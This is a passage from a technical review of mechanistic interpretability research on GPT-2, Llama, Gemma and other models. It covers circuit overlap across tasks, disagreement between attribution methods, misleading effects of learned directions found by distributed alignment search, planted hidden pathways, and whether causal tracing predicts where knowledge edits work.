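In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani measured where the three heads attend from the last token. Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it often has little to contribute. Head 15.18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt, much of it on the tokens that matter for the task: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. This head could be performing a general operation that retrieves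 relevant content. Head 9.21 divides its attention between the start marker and the prompt. Attention patterns alone do not show what a head copies, so these roles are still hypotheses.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had earlier argued for reuse in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, comparing IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. Colored Objects describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the color of one. Using path patching, they found that 25 of the 32 heads in either circuit (78%) were in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer. In IOI, inhibition heads steer the movers away from the wrong name, while in Colored Objects other heads direct them toward the right color.

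Li and Subramani question whether such an overlap shows a shared algorithm, because they found comparable overlap between tasks with no obvious method in common, such as addition and science questions. But their overlap comes mainly from MLP blocks, while the 78% counts only heads, so the objection is weaker than it seems. Merullo and colleagues also traced two less similar tasks, predicting a later year and naming a country's capital. Only 17–25% of the components in those circuits appeared in the IOI or Colored Objects circuits. This second comparison included MLP blocks, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but 78% is clearly more than an arbitrary pair of tasks would share under this method.

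An intervention provides better evidence than the count. GPT-2 medium answers only 49.6% of the Colored Objects questions correctly, although it always names one of the three colors. Its inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over both right and wrong colors. Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colors, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. Some of this gain is expected because the researchers specified which colors were wrong and the negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. But changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and after the full intervention the mover heads attended less to the wrong colors. The connection between inhibition heads and mover heads therefore works in a task where the model normally uses it poorly.

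The particular heads are less general than their roles. In GPT-2 Large, the two tasks share five of the ten heads that most directly affect the output. In GPT-2 XL they share none of the top ten, although several of the IOI heads also act as mover heads on Colored Objects.

A shared head may also help one task and hinder another. On the Colored Objects task, replacing the inhibition heads' normal output slightly improved GPT-2 medium's performance. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for such effects in three models with about 3 billion parameters each. In all 12 combinations of model and task, they found one to three heads whose removal improved accuracy on new examples. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4% to 83.5%.

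They use a small attention model that learns two tasks at once to explain how training could produce such a head. Both tasks contain an input u, which is either 1 or −1. The correct answer doesn't depend on u in task A but includes the term a·u in task B, and the model must give u the same weight c in both. The squared error from u is c² on A and (a − c)² on B, so training settles on c = a/2, with an error of a²/4 on each. If one head carries u, removing it lowers the error on A to 0 and raises the error on B to a². Both tasks use the head, but calling it a shared mechanism would hide the fact that it helps on B and hurts on A.

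### The attribution method changes the circuit too

For the same task, the circuits found with integrated gradients and relevance patching overlap by an average of 0.23, which is less than the 0.56 overlap between the circuits that integrated gradients finds for two different tasks. A researcher who used one method for addition and the other for IOI could therefore find two very different circuits and mistake a difference in method for task specialization.

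The methods also select different kinds of components. In Gemma 2 2B, MLP blocks make up 95% of the IOI circuit found with integrated gradients, but only 19% of the one found with relevance patching. Evidence that tasks share a core of MLP blocks therefore depends partly on the method. In the two Gemma models, component circuits found with relevance patching had specificity gaps of about 13 points, compared with about 1 point or less with integrated gradients.

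Neither method's component circuits are clearly better. The relevance patching circuits have a necessity of only 0.11, so removing them does little more damage than removing random components. The integrated gradients circuits score 0.56, but they contain so many MLP blocks that a matching control may not exist. The neuron results are more reliable because both methods give a necessity of about 0.5 and a gap of more than 25 points, even though they often select different neurons.

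Other analysis choices can matter as much as unit size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) traced IOI in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. About 48% of the circuits placed the behavior mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. The 4% figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and a circuit with 10 edges cannot overlap with one of 10,000 by more than 0.1%. But even among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs differed in which layers mattered most, compared with 38% for random circuits.

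*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports a similar experiment on predicting a later year. Only seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the 330 circuits. But together the circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, so changing the settings mostly changed which edges from this small set were selected.

### Overlap and function

Two circuits with few parts in common may still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this by tracing how Pythia models copy repeated sequences of common or rare tokens. The circuits looked specialized, but edges found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization". Their tests found a difference in small models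 trained to use two separate rules, so the methods can detect at least some specialization.

Mahale's circuits, by contrast, differed in behavior as well as structure. Their agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But a third of them had only ten edges, and many of those may be too small to do the task.

Two circuits can share many edges and still function differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits for variants of the same task. These circuits shared between 30% and 66% of their top edges on average. In one case, a circuit reached 93% faithfulness on its own variant, while a circuit from another variant reached only 39% on that variant, although the two shared 46% of their top edges.

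Comparing circuits by function instead of overlap can reverse a conclusion about the whole model. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares circuits for five tasks that test knowledge of linguistic form with circuits for five that test language use. The overlap between circuits gave no evidence of a single network for linguistic form, but the circuits for linguistic form were similar in which tasks they could perform.

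Low overlap between neuron circuits therefore doesn't by itself show that addition and IOI use different mechanisms. The specificity gap is better evidence because it measures the effect on other tasks, but it only tests what happens when a circuit is removed. A complementary test would keep one task's neurons, ablate the rest and see which other tasks the model can still do.

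## Whether a large effect shows that the network uses the unit

Researchers who favor heads, neurons, directions or features all rely on the same kind of experiment, in which they change the unit and measure the effect on the model's behavior. A large effect does not by itself show that the network normally produces the behavior through that unit, because an intervention can put the network into a state that no ordinary input produces. This risk is greatest when an algorithm has searched for an intervention with a large effect, as distributed alignment search (DAS) does when it trains a direction on the model's output.

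### A direction that works by an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrated the problem with a network of three neurons that outputs its input x unchanged:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0, but changing it would change the output.

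Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third neuron changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching instead along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two neurons, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state, because the source lies 4/√2 further along v than the base. The state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, although the third neuron still has its old value. The disconnected first neuron supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant second neuron passes it to the output. Patching either one alone would have no effect.

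Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI). They used DAS to look for the position signal in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP block, at the last token. This block lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the signal, and the name movers, which read it, but earlier work had found no significant role for the block. Patching the learned direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the whole block increased it by 8%, meaning that the model favored the right name slightly more.

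The block's down-projection turns 3,072 neurons into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations cannot affect its output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random matrices, so a search can find an effective direction even in a block that has learned nothing.

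Another possible explanation for these numbers is that the block contains two subspaces that both carry the position signal but cancel each other out, so that patching the whole block hides them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that explanations based on components don't automatically take precedence over those based on subspaces. They think such cancellation is unlikely because their argument predicts such a direction in almost any MLP block between two components that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those blocks took part in the task.

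Their judgment depends on the assumption that the boundaries between components matter. In the three-neuron network, rotating the hidden axes can make the mixed direction the one that carries the signal. The equivalent rotation in GPT-2 would mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, but the architecture keeps them separate.

### A reply in defense of learned directions

Several developers of DAS objected to the word "illusion". In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), they argued that these effects are facts about distributed representations, and that the test for an illusion also rejects directions that everyone accepts. For example, the third neuron of the toy network obviously carries the signal, but its direction (0, 0, 1) is the sum of (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not.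 Patching only the first part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so this direction fails the test.

That figure depends on leaving the first part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescaled such parts to length 1, which makes the output 5 again here. The mixed direction then also gives 5, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction. So we cannot use the toy network to tell whether the test works. The general point still holds, because activations naturally vary in dimensions that the next layer ignores, and a faithful direction may extend into them too.

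Wu and colleagues also doubted that the direction in GPT-2 mattered much. It made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, while the model normally answers correctly 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts about half of the logit difference matters even if it rarely changes the answer.

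The reply's own measurements support that defense. A direction trained on the whole attention output of layer 8 changed the answer in about 48% of cases, but directions trained on single heads never did. If low accuracy were enough to dismiss a unit, we would also have to dismiss heads 8.6 and 8.10, which are well-established S-inhibition heads.

Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Each direction only has to produce the source's answer for its own pair, and it may not work on any other fact.

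Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure". This is reasonable for claims about what the network could do. But most localization claims are about what it does on ordinary inputs, and the −8% is more informative than the 46.7% for these claims.

### How a part can exceed the whole

Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that they considered faithful. Copying only the component along this direction cut the logit difference by 140.7%, more than the 123.6% cut from copying the entire residual vector at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) asks when part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state.

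In the two-number network described earlier, with readout w = (1, 1) and change Δ = (3, −1), the effects of any two perpendicular directions add up to 2, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed 2 only if the other has a negative effect. As a direction turns, its effect varies between the two values

(w·Δ ± |w||Δ|)/2 = (2 ± √20)/2,

which are 3.24 and −1.24. The maximum lies halfway between the directions of w and Δ, at about (0.97, 0.23).

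Patching along this best direction moves the state by (2.62, 0.62), and patching along its complement moves it by (0.38, −1.62). Switching the prompt lowers the second number by 1, but patching along the best direction raises it by 0.62. Part of the complement's effect of −1.24 comes from undoing that rise, so this effect is not evidence of a separate mechanism that opposes the answer.

The same arithmetic holds in a real network to first order, that is, ignoring terms in the square and higher powers of Δ, with w as the gradient of the output with respect to the state. The network and the prompts fix the range of possible effects, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction ends up. Cross-entropy, the usual objective for DAS, keeps decreasing as the probability of the desired token rises, so it favors the upper end. Training to match the effect of the real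 source prompt would stop at 2 in this example. Patching along Δ also gives exactly 2, which is why a difference of means need not show any excess.

### Changing only the training objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters and on tasks that included verb agreement, sentiment and facts about cities. They first patched the readout, which is the last token's residual stream after the final block. The output depends only on the readout, so copying the whole readout from a source prompt reproduces that prompt's output exactly.

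Directions trained with cross-entropy had effects larger than this whole-state effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Their median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the whole-state effect, depending on the model. The researchers then trained from the same starting directions with a squared-error loss whose target was the source prompt's real effect. The resulting effects were typically about 3% away from that target.

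For tasks with two possible answers, they could also predict the largest possible effect before training, using the angle between w and the average Δ. The prediction was typically within 2–6% of the largest effect they found. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, and at that angle the best direction has about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

Inside the network, a single site usually carries only part of the effect. In six smaller models, cross-entropy directions had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. Much of the excess came from later attention heads. Holding the attention weights at their base-run values removed 58% of the summed excess, but whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect. Apparently, a learned direction can make later positions attend to the patched position when the real source state would not.

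Using the source prompt's full effect as the target for the squared error did not solve the problem here, because most sites carry less than the full effect. When the researchers used each site's own whole-state effect as the target instead, most of the excess disappeared.

### A benchmark ranking reconsidered

The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods for locating linguistic information by how strongly their interventions change the output. Its published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching, which might suggest that DAS isolates the information better. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swapped the token positions of the two prompts, affecting 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this error, linear probes and the difference of means came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, but DAS remained above it.

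They also compared DAS with whole-state patching at the places where DAS worked best in each layer. DAS exceeded whole-state patching there by enough to account for its entire lead, so a method's rank depends partly on how strongly its objective pushes for a large effect. CausalGym's own control, which subtracts a method's score on tasks with arbitrary labels, supports this. After the subtraction, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

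This criticism does not directly apply to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where DAS can outperform the whole vector by separating variables. Its smaller lead over plain coordinates and SAE features could still be partly due to a stronger intervention.

### Reporting a learned effect beside the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

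1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Use the site alone or its added effect when patched together with one other region of the layer, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and not to the site.
3. If the reference is not reliably above 0, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

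They also recommend repeating the learned intervention with attention held fixed. The whole check takes at most five patched runs per pair of prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-0.5B reading the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Each effect is given as a multiple of how much the answer changes when the entire review is switched.

| Site | Learned direction | Whole-state reference | Learned direction, attention fixed | Reading |
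|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Excess, mostly through attention |
| Second "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 0.01 | No evidence that the network uses the site |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | Excess, none of it through attention |

The third kind of site was common in the six smaller models. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction had an effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. The learned directions' effects were mostly small, with a median of 0.04.

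The check measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network, the mixed direction would pass because it changes the output by 4, exactly as much as the whole state does. Conversely, the effect of the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful exceeds its reference by about 14%. An excess is therefore a reason to discount the size of an effect, but not enough to reject the direction.

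### How often interventions use hidden routes

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a "hidden pathway" as any part of a network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but becomes active and influences behavior under an intervention. Researchers normally cannot tell whether an intervention has used one. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' behavior did not change. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them.

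DAS readily found the planted routes. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", these routes supplied most of the effect in 81–100% of DAS's successes, except in one variant that kept every neuron within its normal range. Measuring how far the patched state lay from ordinary states didn't help identify these cases, because on this task the patched states tended to be closer to ordinary ones in successes that used a planted route than in the others. Holding each later neuron within its usual range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared worked better, but this test was unreliable when only the combination of neuron values was unusual.

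In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on verb agreement did, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the subspace that contained the genuine signal. Dramatic hidden pathways may therefore be rare in practice. This is compatible with Tanyel and Ayvaz's finding that effects are often too large. An effect can be too large while every neuron stays within its usual range, and the test does not directly restrict attention weights.

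### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J can recall to test whether changing a fact by editing the layer where researchers located it confirms that location. Such an edit might seem to be stronger evidence than a temporary patch because it is permanent.

They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Paris" in "Paris is located in", until the model no longer produces the answer. It then restores the original MLP outputs in a few adjacent layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They edited facts with ROME, which changes the down-projection matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a new, false answer.

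The tracing results did not predict where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. It did best when they made the editing problem resemble tracing by adding the same noise to the subject. Even then, choosing a layer without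 looking at the tracing results worked better.

They concluded that tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, which need not be where an edit can override it. Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation for the mismatch. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction, and the effect almost vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

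### Edits at randomly chosen heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. They began with a known method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. It trains a probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads, selects the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, and adds a difference-of-means vector to each. These edits worked much better at the selected heads than at random ones, which looks like good evidence that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

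Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. At the selected heads, these edits worked about as well as training the output matrices of every attention layer. They often worked equally well at 16 random heads. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the results of training all the output matrices, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

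A defender of head-level localization could reply that the trained edits were not completely confined to the chosen heads. Each edit acted through those heads, but its strength depended on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so a "single-head" edit could use information from the other 31. The defender could also point out that the selected heads kept a small advantage in multiple-choice tests, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. These heads may be somewhat connected to what the model treats as true, even if they have no special control over the text it generates.

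Neither reply justifies the original inference. The selected heads may still be special, but a successful edit there does not show that they are, because the same edit succeeds elsewhere.

### Later evidence on localization and editing

Studies from 2026 suggest that the connection between tracing effects and editing success varies between models and tasks. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the layers where tracing had the largest effects were almost exactly those where editing worked best, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because editing worked well over a much wider range of layers.

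Researchers who want to test a localization method also need to know the true location. If they take it from another attribution method, they learn only whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem with a testbed that sets where a model will store certain information before the model is trained on it. Knowing the location may still not be enough to choose the best intervention. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on unlearning, the removal of unwanted knowledge. The researchers could accurately identify where they had inserted the information, but the location did not predict which intervention would remove it better.

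Localization can still help. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) combined tracing with a test that transplants weights between models, and found that the MLP layers selected this way were important for making a model forget particular people without damaging other knowledge. This evidence is stronger than evidence from tracing alone because the transplant tests the weights directly. By contrast, *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, found no easy measurement that could predict, before training, whether a localized edit would work better than training the model to imitate corrections.

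Whether an effect counts as "localized" can depend on a cutoff. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) disabled some connections in a 7-billion-parameter model, which improved its performance by 89.3 points. Disabling them only in the first third of the layers gave 43.7 points, and the other two thirds, tested separately, gave 4.3 and 0.5. The study called an effect localized only if one third recovered at least half of the full gain, or 44.7 points, so it classed this effect as distributed. The researchers applied the label only to the intervention and did not claim to have found where the original failure arises.

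### Evidence that separates one unit from another

An optimized intervention is likely to have some success at many sites, whether or not the network uses them. A fair comparison therefore runs the same search at each rival site, as Wang and Veitch did with their trained edits. The fixed vectors were not a neutral test, because the method calculates them from the same activations it used to choose the heads. In a head with low probe accuracy, the vector may be mostly noise.

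A random direction is a useful but weaker control. *MicroLens* (2026) reports swapping one country for another in Gemma 3 4B to change the capital that the model names. The best swap along chosen directions succeeded in 73% of cases and copying the whole state in 99%, while random changes of matched size never succeeded. The effect therefore requires more than an arbitrary change of that size, but it could still depend on a hidden route, because a search can find unused directions that are far more effective than random ones.

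Whole-state patching needs no search and can show that information passes through one site and not another. But it gives the same result in every basis, so it cannot favor one set of directions within a site. Favoring one set requires evidence about what writes to a direction and what reads from it. Makelov and colleagues provided such evidence for the residual direction they had learned with DAS in the IOI task. Without using DAS, they calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.04 for random directions. They also showed that the S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, and that most of its effect remained after they removed the part of it that the name movers cannot read.

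How much of this evidence researchers need depends on their purpose. If they only want a more truthful model, they can use any head where the edit works and has acceptable side effects. But monitoring truthfulness by watching 16 heads requires knowing that the behavior cannot change without involving those heads, and Wang and Veitch's results show that it can.
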